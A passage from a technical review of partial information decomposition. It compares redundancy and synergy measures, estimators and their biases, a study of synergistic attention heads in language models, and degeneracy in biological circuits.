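Critics soon objected that I_min compares amounts of information instead of content, and *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) proposed a replacement. In the standard counterexample, the sources are two independent coin tosses and the target is the pair of results. Each coin carries 1 bit about every possible pair, so I_min gives 1 bit of redundancy, although neither coin carries any information about the other. BROJA and I_dep give 0 bits.

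The shared-exclusions measure can give values outside the segment. It compares the probability of the target's actual value before and after learning only that at least one source has its observed value. In the parity code, suppose that both neurons are 0, so their exclusive-or is 0. Learning that at least one neuron is 0 leaves three equally likely patterns, and the exclusive-or is 0 in only one of them. The probability of the correct value therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the redundancy is log₂(2/3), or −0.585 bits. The other three patterns give the same result. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) reports that advocates of such measures interpret negative values as misinformation.

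### Values for the small codes

The table gives the mutual information in bits and the range of redundancy and synergy over the whole segment. The AND gate's target is 1 only if two independent, equally likely bits are both 1.

| Code and target | I₁ | I₂ | I₁₂ | C | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy code, x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Parity code, exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
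| AND gate, output | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | −0.189 | 0 to 0.311 | 0.189 to 0.5 |
| Triangle code, independent colours, green | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 |
| Triangle code, exactly one colour, which colour | 0.918 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0 |

For the copy and parity codes, the segment shrinks to a point, so every measure with non-negative atoms gives the same result, and PID works well. PID also distinguishes the parity code from a code with two indispensable steps in a chain. A negative interaction under removal cannot distinguish these two codes.

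The AND gate has no such agreed answer. If both inputs are 0, either is enough to determine that the output is 0. If only one input is 0, only that input is enough, and if both are 1, both are needed to determine that the output is 1. The three mutual informations do not determine how much of the 0.311 bits that each input provides about the output is shared between them.

In the fourth row, each colour is present on half of all inputs, independently of the others, with a strength of 1. The second neuron is proportional to green minus blue, so its value shows whether green is present only when exactly one of those two colours is. This happens on half of inputs, so the neuron carries 0.5 bits about green's presence. The first neuron is red minus half the sum of green and blue. Its value shows whether green is present only when it is 1, which means red is alone, or −1, which means green and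 blue are present without red. Those cases make up a quarter of inputs and give 0.25 bits. The two neurons together leave green's presence undetermined only when all three colours are present or none is, which is a quarter of inputs, so they carry 0.75 bits.

The measures disagree about how much of this is redundant:

| Measure | AND gate | Green | Two coins | Parity code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Fi | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
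| I_dep | 0.082 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| BROJA | 0.311 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| I_min | 0.311 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| MMI | 0.311 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.123 | 0.208 | 0.415 | −0.585 |

The value of 0.25 for green is misleading as a measure of spare copies. The first neuron identifies green's state only when green and blue are both present or both absent, and the second only when exactly one of them is present, so neither can back up the other. BROJA still counts the first neuron's information about green as redundant because the second neuron identifies green more often, so someone who could see only one neuron would never do better with the first.

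In the last row of the first table, exactly one colour is present and all three are equally likely. The second neuron has a different value for each colour, so it carries all 1.585 bits. The first neuron only separates red from the other two colours, so it carries 0.918 bits, all of which the second neuron also carries. The remaining 0.667 bits are unique to the second neuron, and there is no synergy.

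### Redundancy and synergy that cancel out

The zero-overlap end of the segment, which the green example favours, can also be wrong. Suppose two heads each contain one neuron from the copy code and one from the parity code, and the target consists of both x and the exclusive-or. Each head alone supplies x, which is 1 bit. Together they supply 2 bits, so C is 0. With zero overlap, each head has 1 bit of unique information and there is no redundancy, even though x is available from each head. I_dep, BROJA, I_min and MMI all give the expected answer of 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy.

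The two coins also have mutual informations of 1, 1 and 2 bits, but each coin holds a bit of its own. No formula that uses only these three numbers can tell the two cases apart. Van Santen and colleagues therefore compare the actual distribution with the most random one that has the same relationships between every pair of variables. The difference in entropy measures the structure that exists only among all three variables. It is 1 bit in the heads example and 0 in the coins example, and researchers can use a standard statistical test to check whether it differs from zero. Van Santen and colleagues propose a measure that gives a nonzero overlap only when this three-way structure occurs alongside pairwise redundancy.

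Large overlaps often come from the choice of measure. Van Santen and colleagues simulated pairs of sources that each shifted the log-odds of a yes-or-no target, with no interaction between them. MMI's synergy exceeded 1% of the total information in 86% of cases. Overlap made up 68% of MMI's synergy in these simulations, and a different non-negative measure could have set all of it to zero. They recommend reporting the length of the segment alongside any value from MMI or BROJA.

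### Why the atoms do not reveal compression

In both rows for the triangle code, three features share two neurons with the same weights, so the compression is the same. The inputs and the target differ, and one row has a co-information of 0 while the other has 0.918 bits of redundancy and no synergy.

An uncompressed code can also give the same numbers as a compressed one. Suppose two unreliable neurons represent a single feature. On a quarter of inputs only the first neuron shows the feature's value, on half only the second does, and on the remaining quarter neither does. The neurons carry 0.25 and 0.5 bits separately and 0.75 bits together, the same amounts as for green in the triangle code. The segment is therefore the same in both cases, even though this network is uncompressed, with two dimensions for one feature.

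PID cannot separate these cases because it describes how several sources relate to one target, while compression depends on how many features share a space. Combining the features into one target doesn't solve the problem. If the target is the full combination of red, green and blue, each present half the time, the first neuron of the triangle code carries 2.25 bits, the second carries 1.5 bits and the two together carry 2.75 bits. The co-information is +1 bit, because each neuron shows whether green and blue are in the same state. A researcher using PID would correctly find at least 1 bit of redundancy in a code that most people would, also correctly, call compressed.

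### Three or more sources

With three sources, information can be available in more complicated ways, such as from either unit 1 alone or units 2 and 3 together. Williams and Beer arranged these possibilities in a lattice, a diagram that orders them by how easily one can obtain the information. Each position has an atom, which one finds by calculating the redundancy at that position and subtracting all the atoms below it.

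The number of atoms in the lattice grows very quickly, from 4 for two sources to 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and more than 7.8 million for six. Mutual information gives only 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 equations respectively, so the atoms' values depend almost entirely on the choice of measure.

A deeper problem is that some reasonable requirements contradict each other. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, proved that BROJA's division for two sources does not extend to non-negative atoms on the whole lattice. In the usual counterexample, two neurons are independent random bits, a third is their exclusive-or, and the target is the pattern of all three. The contradiction follows from requiring that atoms are never negative, that relabelling the target's values does not change the atoms, and that two independent sources share no information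 about a target consisting of those two sources.

1. Any two of the neurons are independent and determine the third, so the full pattern is only a relabelling of their two values. No two neurons therefore share any redundancy.
2. Each neuron carries 1 bit, and the other two together also determine that bit. It must belong to the atom for information available either from that neuron or from the other two together.
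3. There are three such atoms of 1 bit each, which makes 3 bits. But the whole pattern contains only 2 bits, so some other atom has to be negative.

This is a practical form of redundant encoding. Any one of the three neurons can fail without loss of information, which is why engineers add parity bits. The code is redundant even though no neuron duplicates another, and the lattice has no consistent place for that redundancy. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) attributes the problem to the assumption that atoms must add up to the total, and proposes a different framework for three variables. Other papers drop one of the three requirements instead.

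A different conflict arises with only two sources. By the chain rule for mutual information, the information about a pair of features is the information about the first plus the information about the second once the first is known. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) proves that redundancy cannot follow this rule if the atoms are non-negative and do not depend on how one labels the target.

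Liardi and colleagues discuss an example with two independent coins in which the redundancy is 1 bit or 0, depending on which part of the target is considered first. The target consists of the first coin and the exclusive-or of both. If the exclusive-or is considered first, the redundancy starts at 0 because neither coin alone carries any information about it. Once the exclusive-or is known, either coin determines the other, so both supply the first coin's value and the redundancy rises to 1 bit. If the first coin is considered first instead, the redundancy starts at 0 because the second coin carries no information about it. Once the first coin is known, it provides no further information about the exclusive-or, so the redundancy stays at 0.

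Analysing features one at a time and adding up the results can therefore give the wrong redundancy for the whole set. A similar problem can arise when one source is already known, for example when a researcher studies two heads given the output of a third. *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) proves that no measure can meet all of the paper's requirements for such cases. In its counterexample, one measure gives zero redundancy where the co-information is 0.123 bits, so its synergy must be −0.123 bits.

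### Merging sources and O-information

One way to avoid the lattice is to merge the sources into two groups, such as a single head and all the other heads. The three equations and the segment then apply as before. But if the merged group carries at least as much information about the target as the single head, MMI always assigns the head no unique information. It counts everything the head carries as redundant and anything the head adds to the group as synergy. Van Santen and colleagues point to a study of psychiatric symptom networks that used MMI in this way and found unique information at or near zero for every connection. MMI would give that result for any data in which the merged symptoms were the more informative source.

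The results for different groups can also conflict, even after merging. Each comparison on its own has a solution with zero overlap, but often no single non-negative decomposition gives zero overlap in all of them. Van Santen and colleagues found that no such decomposition existed for 21–79% of random three-source distributions, depending on how they generated the distributions.

A cheaper summary is the O-information, which does not try to separate the atoms. For n variables it is

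Ω = (n − 2) H(all) + Σ [H(Xᵢ) − H(all except Xᵢ)]

where H is entropy. A positive value means that redundancy dominates, and a negative value means that synergy does. It needs only 2n + 1 entropies. For two sources and a target, it equals the co-information, so it is +1 for the copy code and −1 for the parity code. It requires no definition of redundancy, but large amounts of redundancy and synergy can cancel out, as they do for the two heads with a copied neuron and a parity neuron each.

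The O-information also treats all variables alike, so it includes relationships among the units that have nothing to do with the feature of interest. Its sign does not show whether a unit is dispensable. The three neurons with a parity bit score 2 − 3 = −1, which indicates synergy, although any one of them can be removed without losing information. Adding the target as a fourth variable changes the score to +1.

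### Choosing a measure by its purpose

Defenders of PID reply that a measure does not need every desirable property if its values have a clear use. Matthias and colleagues consider BROJA a plausible example because its interpretation in terms of decisions may make up for its violation of the chain rule. As *Computing the Unique Information* (2017) explains, a source has no unique information under BROJA exactly when the other source is at least as good for every decision problem in which one has to predict the target. This result alone shows when unique information is zero but does not determine the amount otherwise, as *Quantifying unique information* (2013), which introduced the idea, acknowledges.

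*Broadcast Channel Cooperative Gain* (Tian and Shamai, 2025) gives BROJA's synergy a meaning in terms of communication. When a transmitter sends separate messages to two receivers through one signal, the synergy is a lower bound on how much the total communication rate can rise if the receivers pool what they receive. For Gaussian signals, it equals that increase.

The triangle code can serve as such a channel. Suppose a sender turns green on and off equally often, red and blue vary at random, and each receiver sees one neuron. Without pooling, the receivers can obtain at most 0.5 bits per signal in total, which the sender can approach by ignoring the receiver that sees the first neuron. Pooling raises the total to 0.75 bits, and the gain of 0.25 bits is BROJA's synergy for green.

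This is a sound reason to use BROJA for questions about separate readers, but finding spare copies is a different problem. BROJA's redundancy depends only on how each source relates to the target, not on whether the sources are right on the same inputs. Van Santen and colleagues give the example of two units that each report the value of a bit and are wrong 10% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the second unit adds no information to the first. If their mistakes are independent, adding the second unit raises the information from 0.531 to 0.742 bits. BROJA gives 0.531 bits of redundancy in both cases.

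Liardi and colleagues, who compared 19 measures on 20 properties, also recommend choosing a measure to suit its purpose. Atoms need to be non-negative if they are to represent information that one could transmit, but negative values may be useful for studying changes in belief. BROJA has 16 of the 20 properties, more than any other measure, but it applies only to two sources.

Some questions can be answered without making that choice. To find out whether the first of two neurons is spare, for example, a researcher can compare the information it supplies alone, I₁, with the information lost without it, I₁₂ − I₂. In the copy code these are 1 bit and 0, so the first neuron is fully spare. In the parity code they are 0 and 1 bit. For green in the triangle code with independent colours, both are 0.25 bits, so removing the first neuron loses as much information as it supplies alone, even though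 BROJA, I_min and MMI all classify that information as redundant.

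## Applying information decomposition to network activations

Researchers can calculate mutual information exactly for the small codes, but for a trained network they have to estimate it from a limited sample of activations, which may have thousands of dimensions. They also have to choose the sources, the target and a way to simplify each activation vector, and these choices can make the same two attention heads look independent, redundant or synergistic.

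### Sources, targets and reductions

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out that the theory does not specify which parts, target, timescale or redundancy measure to use. In a language model, a part could be a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. They recommend justifying each choice and repeating the analysis with at least one alternative.

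The meaning of "redundant" depends on the target. Blümel, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks*, studied networks that store patterns and recover them from corrupted versions. Their target was the output of one neuron, and the two sources were the input it receives from other neurons and its correct value in the stored pattern. Below the classical network's capacity of about 0.14 stored patterns per neuron, redundancy was high and the other atoms were close to zero. But the correct value is not part of the working network and could not replace the input from other neurons, so redundancy here shows that the neuron gives the right output, not that it has a spare source.

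Blümel and colleagues then trained each neuron to maximise this redundancy, which raised the capacity to 1.59 patterns per neuron. Maximising the ordinary mutual information between the output and the correct value raised the capacity to 1.62, so the improvement did not require the decomposition.

Many estimators accept only single numbers, so researchers often reduce a vector to its norm, or length. In the triangle code, red, green and blue at strength 1 all produce vectors of length 1. If exactly one colour is present at that strength, the two neurons' activations determine which one it is, but their norm carries no information about it.

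Reducing the target can also change the result. Suppose the target has two independent, normally distributed components, each with variance 1. Head 1 measures the first component and reduces its uncertainty to a variance of 1/4. Head 2 does the same for the second component, and their errors are independent. The BROJA atoms, in bits, are:

| Target | Unique to head 1 | Unique to head 2 | Redundancy | Synergy |
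|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both components | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Their sum | 0 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

The heads have nothing in common in either row. But *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form* (Sheelo, Golan and Pakman, 2026) explains that BROJA is identical to MMI when the variables are Gaussian and the target is a single number. At least one source then has no unique information, whatever the data.

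### Choosing an estimator

The main families of estimator differ in what they assume and in how they fail:

| Estimator | Assumption | Samples needed | Feasible size | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binning with an exact solver | Each unit has a few discrete levels | Many per combination of levels | A few single-number units | Joint information too high |
| Gaussian formulas | Activations and target are jointly normal | More than the target's dimensions plus those of the larger source | About a thousand dimensions or more | Wrong atoms for other distributions |
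| Neural approximations to BROJA | A trained network can fit the distributions | Enough to train the network | Hundreds of dimensions or more | Training error, often too little synergy |
| Continuous shared exclusions | Densities are smooth | Rises quickly with dimension | A few dimensions | Poor accuracy in high dimensions |

Binning is the simplest approach. Eight levels for each of two sources and a target give 512 possible combinations, and the researcher estimates the probability of each. Liang and colleagues (2023) then use a convex optimisation method, CVX, to calculate the BROJA atoms. This approach works only if the sources have few possible values.

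Gaussian formulas need only variances and covariances. Sheelo and colleagues found an exact formula for BROJA in this case. Let Γ₁ be the covariance of the target that remains after one observes source 1, and Γ₂ the covariance that remains after one observes source 2. Solving Γ₂v = λΓ₁v gives one value of λ for each dimension of the target. If λ is above 1, source 1 leaves less uncertainty in that direction than source 2 does. The unique information is

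U₁ = ½ Σ max(log₂ λᵢ, 0)

U₂ = ½ Σ max(−log₂ λᵢ, 0)

In the example with two components, the values of λ are 4 and 1/4, so each head has 1 bit of unique information. Earlier methods had to search for the answer step by step. For one analysis of brain images, the formula took 14.5 minutes, while the search was projected to take 21 days.

The formula still requires a usable estimate of the covariances. If the larger source is a 4,096-dimensional activation vector and the target has ten dimensions, 4,106 samples are too few unless the calculation uses regularisation (adjusting the estimates to make them stable) or dimensionality reduction. An accurate result requires many more samples. Sheelo and colleagues also recommend resampling the data to correct for bias.

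Neural activations are often not normally distributed. Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions*, tested how much this matters. They drew samples from Gaussian distributions with known atoms, then distorted each variable with an invertible function, which leaves the atoms unchanged. With two-dimensional sources and a two-dimensional target, they obtained:

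| | Redundancy | Unique to source 1 | Unique to source 2 | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Gaussian method on the distorted data | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Flow-PID | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

The Gaussian method assigned more unique information to the wrong source, even with a million samples. Zhao and colleagues propose Flow-PID, which first trains invertible neural networks to make the data approximately Gaussian. Flow-PID ranked the atoms correctly but underestimated all of them. With sources of 100 and 60 dimensions, it estimated the synergy as 0.25 when the true value was 0.57.

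Zhao and colleagues also tested discrete targets. On a dataset with 0.56 of synergy and nothing else, both Flow-PID and BATCH, a neural method from Liang and colleagues, wrongly reported redundancy. Flow-PID estimated 0.30 of synergy and 0.12 of redundancy, while BATCH estimated 0.15 and 0.11.

The correct values for real data are unknown, but some estimates can be ruled out. On a sarcasm detection dataset, Flow-PID's atoms for audio and text add up to 1.88. A yes-or-no label contains at most 1 bit, so nearly half of that total must be error. Zhao and colleagues treat Flow-PID's larger totals as an advantage over BATCH, whose totals they consider too low given the accuracy that models reach on these datasets.

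The shared-exclusions measure also has a continuous version, which Ehrlich and colleagues published in 2024 with an estimator based on the distances between neighbouring samples. Blümel and colleagues used the discrete version because it is differentiable, which they needed for training, and combined it with smoothed binning. A measure chosen for its differentiability may not be the best one for finding spare copies.

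### How small samples create synergy

In a small sample, unrelated variables seem slightly related by chance, and an estimator counts these chance patterns as information. The error grows with the number of possible combinations of values. Two sources together have more combinations than either alone, so the estimator overestimates their joint information by more, and the excess looks like synergy.

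Suppose each source and the target have L levels, and a researcher estimates their probabilities by counting N samples. To a first approximation, the estimate for a single source is too high by (L − 1)²/(2N ln 2) bits, and the estimate for both sources together is too high by (L² − 1)(L − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits. The co-information therefore has a bias of

−(L − 1)³ / (2N ln 2)

Van Santen and colleagues give this formula and show that, to the same approximation, all of the bias is in the estimate of the structure that exists only among all three variables.

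With eight levels, 1,000 samples and no real relationship between the variables, the estimates are about 0.035 bits for each source and 0.318 bits for the two together. MMI would turn these into 0.035 bits of redundancy and 0.283 bits of synergy. Doubling the sample halves the errors. Using four levels instead of eight reduces the joint error to about 0.03 bits but discards detail.

To measure the bias, a researcher can shuffle the target values among the samples and repeat the calculation. Shuffling preserves the relationship between the sources but breaks their connection to the target, so any remaining information is error. Subtracting the average over many shuffles removes much of the bias when the real relationship is weak. This correction is less accurate when the relationship is strong, because some combinations of values are then common and others are rare or absent.

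Successive tokens need a different control because their activations are often similar. A hundred similar values provide less evidence than a hundred independent ones, and shuffling them individually doesn't account for this. Riedl and Rosas recommend shuffling time series in blocks, which keeps most neighbouring values together. They also ask researchers to state what their control preserves and what it destroys. Flow-PID and BATCH missed information in the tests with known answers, and no shuffled control can recover information that an estimator has missed.

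### How many neurons must be read together

In 2023, Ehrlich and colleagues proposed a single number, called representational complexity, to summarise how a layer distributes its information about a target. For each atom, one finds the smallest number of neurons that can supply the information, then averages these numbers, weighted by the size of each atom. With two neurons, only the synergy requires both, so the complexity is

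1 + S/I₁₂

The copy code has a complexity of 1 and the parity code 2. For green in the triangle code with independent colours, the complexity is 1 if the overlap between redundancy and synergy is zero, but 1.33 under BROJA. If exactly one colour is present and the target is its identity, the complexity is 1, the lowest possible value. Like the atoms it is built from, the measure cannot be used to detect compression.

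Ehrlich and colleagues studied image classifiers whose activations had a limited number of levels, and found that complexity fell from one hidden layer to the next and during training. The full lattice is too large to calculate for most layers, so they also sampled small groups of neurons. This sampling misses information that requires more neurons than each group contains.

Proca and colleagues (2024) studied synergy in networks that learn several tasks. According to Riedl and Rosas's summary, synergy increased as the networks learned more diverse tasks, and tasks that required combining inputs depended on synergistic neurons. Dropout increased redundancy, which fits the idea that it encourages networks to keep spare copies of information. This early attempt to connect the atoms to performance preceded the use of similar methods on large language models.

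### A synergistic core in language models

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) examined models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, and DeepSeek V2 Lite. Their units of analysis were attention heads, except in DeepSeek, where they used experts (alternative blocks among which the model chooses for each token). They gave the models 60 prompts, ranging from correcting grammar to writing an empathetic dialogue. The models generated 100 tokens per prompt, and the researchers recorded the norm of every head's output at each token.

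They then measured, for each pair of heads, how well the heads' current norms predicted their next norms. Their method, integrated information decomposition, classifies information as redundant, unique to the first head, unique to the second, or synergistic, both before and after the step. This gives 4 × 4 = 16 atoms. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used two of them, the information that is synergistic at both times and the information that is redundant at both times. They averaged each atom over all pairs that included a given head, ranked the heads on each average, and subtracted one rank from the other.

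Heads in the middle layers ranked as the most synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers as the most redundant. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. The result is based on a difference between ranks, so it does not show whether a head has more synergy than redundancy in bits.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether the ranking mattered in three ways:

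- They removed heads one after another, starting with the most synergistic. This changed the model's next-token probabilities more than removing heads in random order.
- They added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic quarter of heads. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell more than it did with noise in random heads, and noise in the most redundant heads did the least harm.
- They fine-tuned half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. With reinforcement learning, training the most synergistic half gave higher accuracy than training a random half or the most redundant half. With supervised fine-tuning, there was no significant difference.

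Under reinforcement learning, the advantage was 1.4 standard deviations over random heads and 5.0 over redundant heads, with five runs per condition. These figures are relative to the variation between runs, so they do not measure the model's gain in percentage points.

The interventions are good evidence that the ranking identifies heads that matter for these tasks, but weaker evidence that those heads matter because of synergy. The most synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, whereas a random selection includes heads from every layer. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues do not describe a control matched by layer, so the difference in effect could come from concentrating the damage, or the training, in the middle of the network.

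Depth does not obviously explain their result, however, since they cite several studies in which the middle layers were easy to remove. They suggest that those studies used tasks that required little integration. Comparing the synergistic heads with random heads from the same layers would show whether the result comes from synergy or depth.

### What the synergy score may be measuring

Another concern is the redundancy measure, which the two papers report differently. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues name I_min, but Riedl and Rosas, one of whom worked on both papers, report that the study used MMI. Both measures tend to give large overlaps, as they did for the two independent coins.

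The same problem can arise between two heads. Suppose each head's norm carries 1 bit about its own next value and none about the other head's. For normally distributed norms, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87 between one token and the next. One would expect 1 bit of unique information for each head and nothing else. With MMI, the 16 atoms are instead:

| Now ↓ / Next → | Redundant | Unique to head 1 | Unique to head 2 | Synergistic |
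|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Unique to head 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unique to head 2 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Synergistic | +1 | −1 | −1 | +2 |

The atoms correctly add up to 2 bits, but the persistent synergy is 2 bits even though the heads are unrelated. MMI counts the heads' separate predictions of the next pair of norms as redundant, so other atoms must offset this to keep the total at 2 bits. A redundancy measure that gives zero for independent coins would leave only the two unique atoms of 1 bit each. If the two norms were identical, the persistent redundancy would be 1 bit and every other atom would be 0.

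A high rank could therefore mean that a head's norm changes slowly and independently of other heads' norms. To check this, a researcher could pair a head's norms on one prompt with another head's norms on a different prompt. This would remove any real interaction between the heads, so a large remaining synergy would have to come from the method.

Using norms also limits what the result shows about encoding. Two heads could write different names with the same strength, or become active together at punctuation while carrying unrelated information. In both cases the norms would look redundant even though neither head could replace the other. The target is also the heads' own future norms, not a feature of the input. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm cannot capture everything a head encodes.

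Decomposing pairs also misses codes that involve larger groups, such as a parity code across three heads. Pairwise synergy can arise even when the network's computation involves no interaction, as with the unrelated norms. A pairwise synergy score, whether high or low, is therefore not enough to determine how the heads work together.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues list three other limitations. They left out MLP layers, wrote their own prompts for the observational part, and tested fine-tuning but not training from scratch. They suggest using local information measures, which apply to individual tokens, to find when several heads depend on each other. If those measures used the heads' full outputs, they would be more informative about encoding than an average over norms.

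### The case for a common framework

Riedl and Rosas use the synergistic core as a main example. They argue that AI researchers use "synergy" to mean several different things, including interactions between heads, superposition and the advantage of a team over its members. Without a shared definition, claims about synergy cannot be compared or disputed. They propose that a system's behaviour should count as emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about a relevant outcome.

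Riedl and Rosas think the vocabulary of information decomposition can help researchers rule out alternative explanations, even in studies that do not calculate the full decomposition. In their example, people answered questions with help from an AI model and improved even on questions that the model could not answer alone. Riedl and Rosas reason that the model carries almost no information about the answers to those questions, so neither its unique information nor redundancy can account for the improvement. This is not quite conclusive, because even a wrong answer can carry information by ruling out an option.

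The same reasoning applies to network activations. Suppose a head alone carries no information about a feature on some set of inputs. Any non-negative measure must then assign it zero redundant and zero unique information. If this head and a second head together carry more information about the feature than the second head alone, the difference must be synergy. Choosing such inputs avoids the disagreement between measures.

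The proposal's main weakness as a shared standard is that users must choose a redundancy measure. Riedl and Rosas recommend reporting a second measure that could disagree with the first. They cite a study of groups of language-model agents that used I_min and MMI, but this pair provides a weak check because both measures treat independent coins as redundant.

Following their reporting guidelines would expose several of the problems above. The guidelines call for testing software on codes with known answers, including copying, parity, the AND gate and a case with only unique information. The last case distinguishes MMI from BROJA, and the example of two unrelated norms is a version of it. The guidelines also call for correcting bias, using suitable shuffled controls and stating whether the claim concerns observed activations or interventions.

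### What activations carry and what the network uses

Decomposing the information in observed activations does not show whether the network uses that information. For example, Makelov and colleagues describe a network with hidden units (x, 0, x) in which later computation ignores the first unit. PID still correctly classifies the information that the first and third units carry about x as fully redundant.

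One way to measure use is to set the units to random values, independently of each other, and calculate their mutual information with the output. In this network, the first unit would then carry no information about the output. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, develop this idea into a decomposition. For discrete units, they give every combination of values the same probability. This breaks any correlation between the sources, so the information they carry together is never less than the sum of what they carry separately. Yang and colleagues prove that redundancy is then zero, and the other atoms are

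U₁ = I₁, U₂ = I₂, S = I₁₂ − I₁ − I₂

This needs no lattice and extends easily to many units. For any number of discrete sources, the synergy is the joint information minus the sum of the separate amounts, and it cannot be negative.

Setting the sources independently eliminates redundancy only under some definitions. BROJA, I_min and MMI all find 0.311 bits of redundancy in the AND gate, even though its inputs are independent. Riedl and Rosas distinguish between source redundancy, which comes from correlations between the sources, and mechanistic redundancy, which comes from how the system combines them. Setting the sources independently removes only source redundancy. Yang and colleagues' formulas give the zero-overlap solution, which assigns the AND gate no redundancy and 0.189 bits of synergy.

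The copy code shows what this changes. If a researcher sets its two neurons to 0 or 1 independently and takes the output as the target, the results depend on the readout:

| Readout | Each neuron alone | Both | Synergy | Interaction under removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of the two | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.189 | +1 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 if the average exceeds 3/4, otherwise 0 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.189 | −1 |

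The maximum and the threshold have identical information values, although the maximum needs only one working copy and the threshold needs both. The values match because exchanging the labels 0 and 1 turns one readout into the other without changing mutual information. Removing neurons distinguishes the two readouts because removal always pushes a neuron towards 0. The average has the most synergy here, although it only adds the two contributions. Its three possible outputs reveal both neurons' values only when the neurons agree, so knowing one neuron's value makes the output more informative about the other.

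Setting activations independently also creates states that the network may never reach. In the copy code, half of the combinations, (0, 1) and (1, 0), do not occur in normal operation. In a trained network, such states could activate a dormant path. For continuous activations, the researcher must also choose a range of values, and a wider range can make a weak or unused effect look important.

Yang and colleagues demonstrated their method on small logical networks, simulated continuous systems and a neural network that forecasts air pollution. They caution that the air pollution analysis describes the forecasting model, not the atmosphere, because factors missing from the data could explain some of the relationships. This limitation matters less when studying a language model's computation, because researchers have the model's weights and can run each intervention on the model itself.

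## Degeneracy in neuroscience as a guide

Two units may carry the same information about a feature because they are copies, or because they are different mechanisms that can do the same job. Information decomposition cannot tell these cases apart. Biologists call the second case degeneracy, and neuroscientists have studied how to detect it by damaging networks. This research is relevant to backup heads, which take over part of another head's work but may also have jobs of their own.

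### Redundancy, degeneracy and multifunctionality

Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally reviewed examples of degeneracy from across biology in 2001. Whitacre (2010) builds on their account in *Degeneracy* and defines degenerate parts as those that are interchangeable under some conditions but perform different functions under others. For example, cells can break down glucose through glycolysis or the pentose phosphate pathway. Either can substitute for the other if necessary, although their overall effects on metabolism differ.

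Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, contrast degeneracy with two other properties:

| Term in biology | Meaning | Nearest case in a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Identical parts serve the same function | Two heads with the same weights and inputs |
| Degeneracy | Different parts can serve the same function | A backup head that does something else on other prompts |
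| Multifunctionality | One part serves several functions | A polysemantic neuron |

Biologists therefore use "redundancy" more narrowly than the term "redundant encoding", which does not require identical parts.

Multifunctionality is the closest of the three to compression, but a part can serve several functions without compressing them. For example, each neuron in the rotated code with two features and two neurons helps represent both features, but the code is not compressed.

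The degenerate parts Whitacre describes also perform more than one function. Removing one can leave the shared function intact but damage a function that only it performs. A test limited to the shared function would make the part look dispensable.

Edelman and Gally argued that planned systems lack parts with overlapping functions, because engineers usually give each component one function and add identical spares for safety. Nobody assigns functions to the attention heads of a trained network, so in this respect it is more like an evolved system. Its heads are therefore more likely to overlap partly in function than to be exact duplicates.

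### The genetic code and the pyloric rhythm

The standard example of degeneracy is the genetic code. A codon is a group of three nucleotides, and there are 64 possible codons but only 20 amino acids. In *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping*, Ozkirli, Herzog and Jastrzębowska (2025) point out that UCU, UCC, UCA and UCG all specify serine, so a mutation in the last nucleotide doesn't change the amino acid.

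This protection does not come from spare copies. If a deletion removes a serine codon from a gene, the other spellings of serine do not replace it. Likewise, in the parity code, (0, 1) and (1, 0) both represent 1, but losing either neuron destroys the feature. Ozkirli and colleagues describe a more extreme case, an imaginary animal with 60 neurons that lifts one limb when it sees red and the other when it sees green. The pattern of activity changes from trial to trial while the response stays the same, and no group of fewer than 60 neurons reveals the colour.

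The pyloric rhythm, a pattern of neural activity that controls part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters, is an example of degeneracy at the level of whole circuits. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of a circuit model to test how precisely its neurons and synapses had to be tuned. Bernard (2023), in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, describes two versions with very similar rhythms but very different conductances (how easily current flows through ion channels and synapses). Recordings from animals confirmed that circuits with different properties can produce the same rhythm.

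Bernard uses this example to criticise averaging. If a researcher blocks one kind of potassium channel, the rhythm may weaken in an animal that depends on that channel and hardly change in another, so the average effect may describe neither animal.

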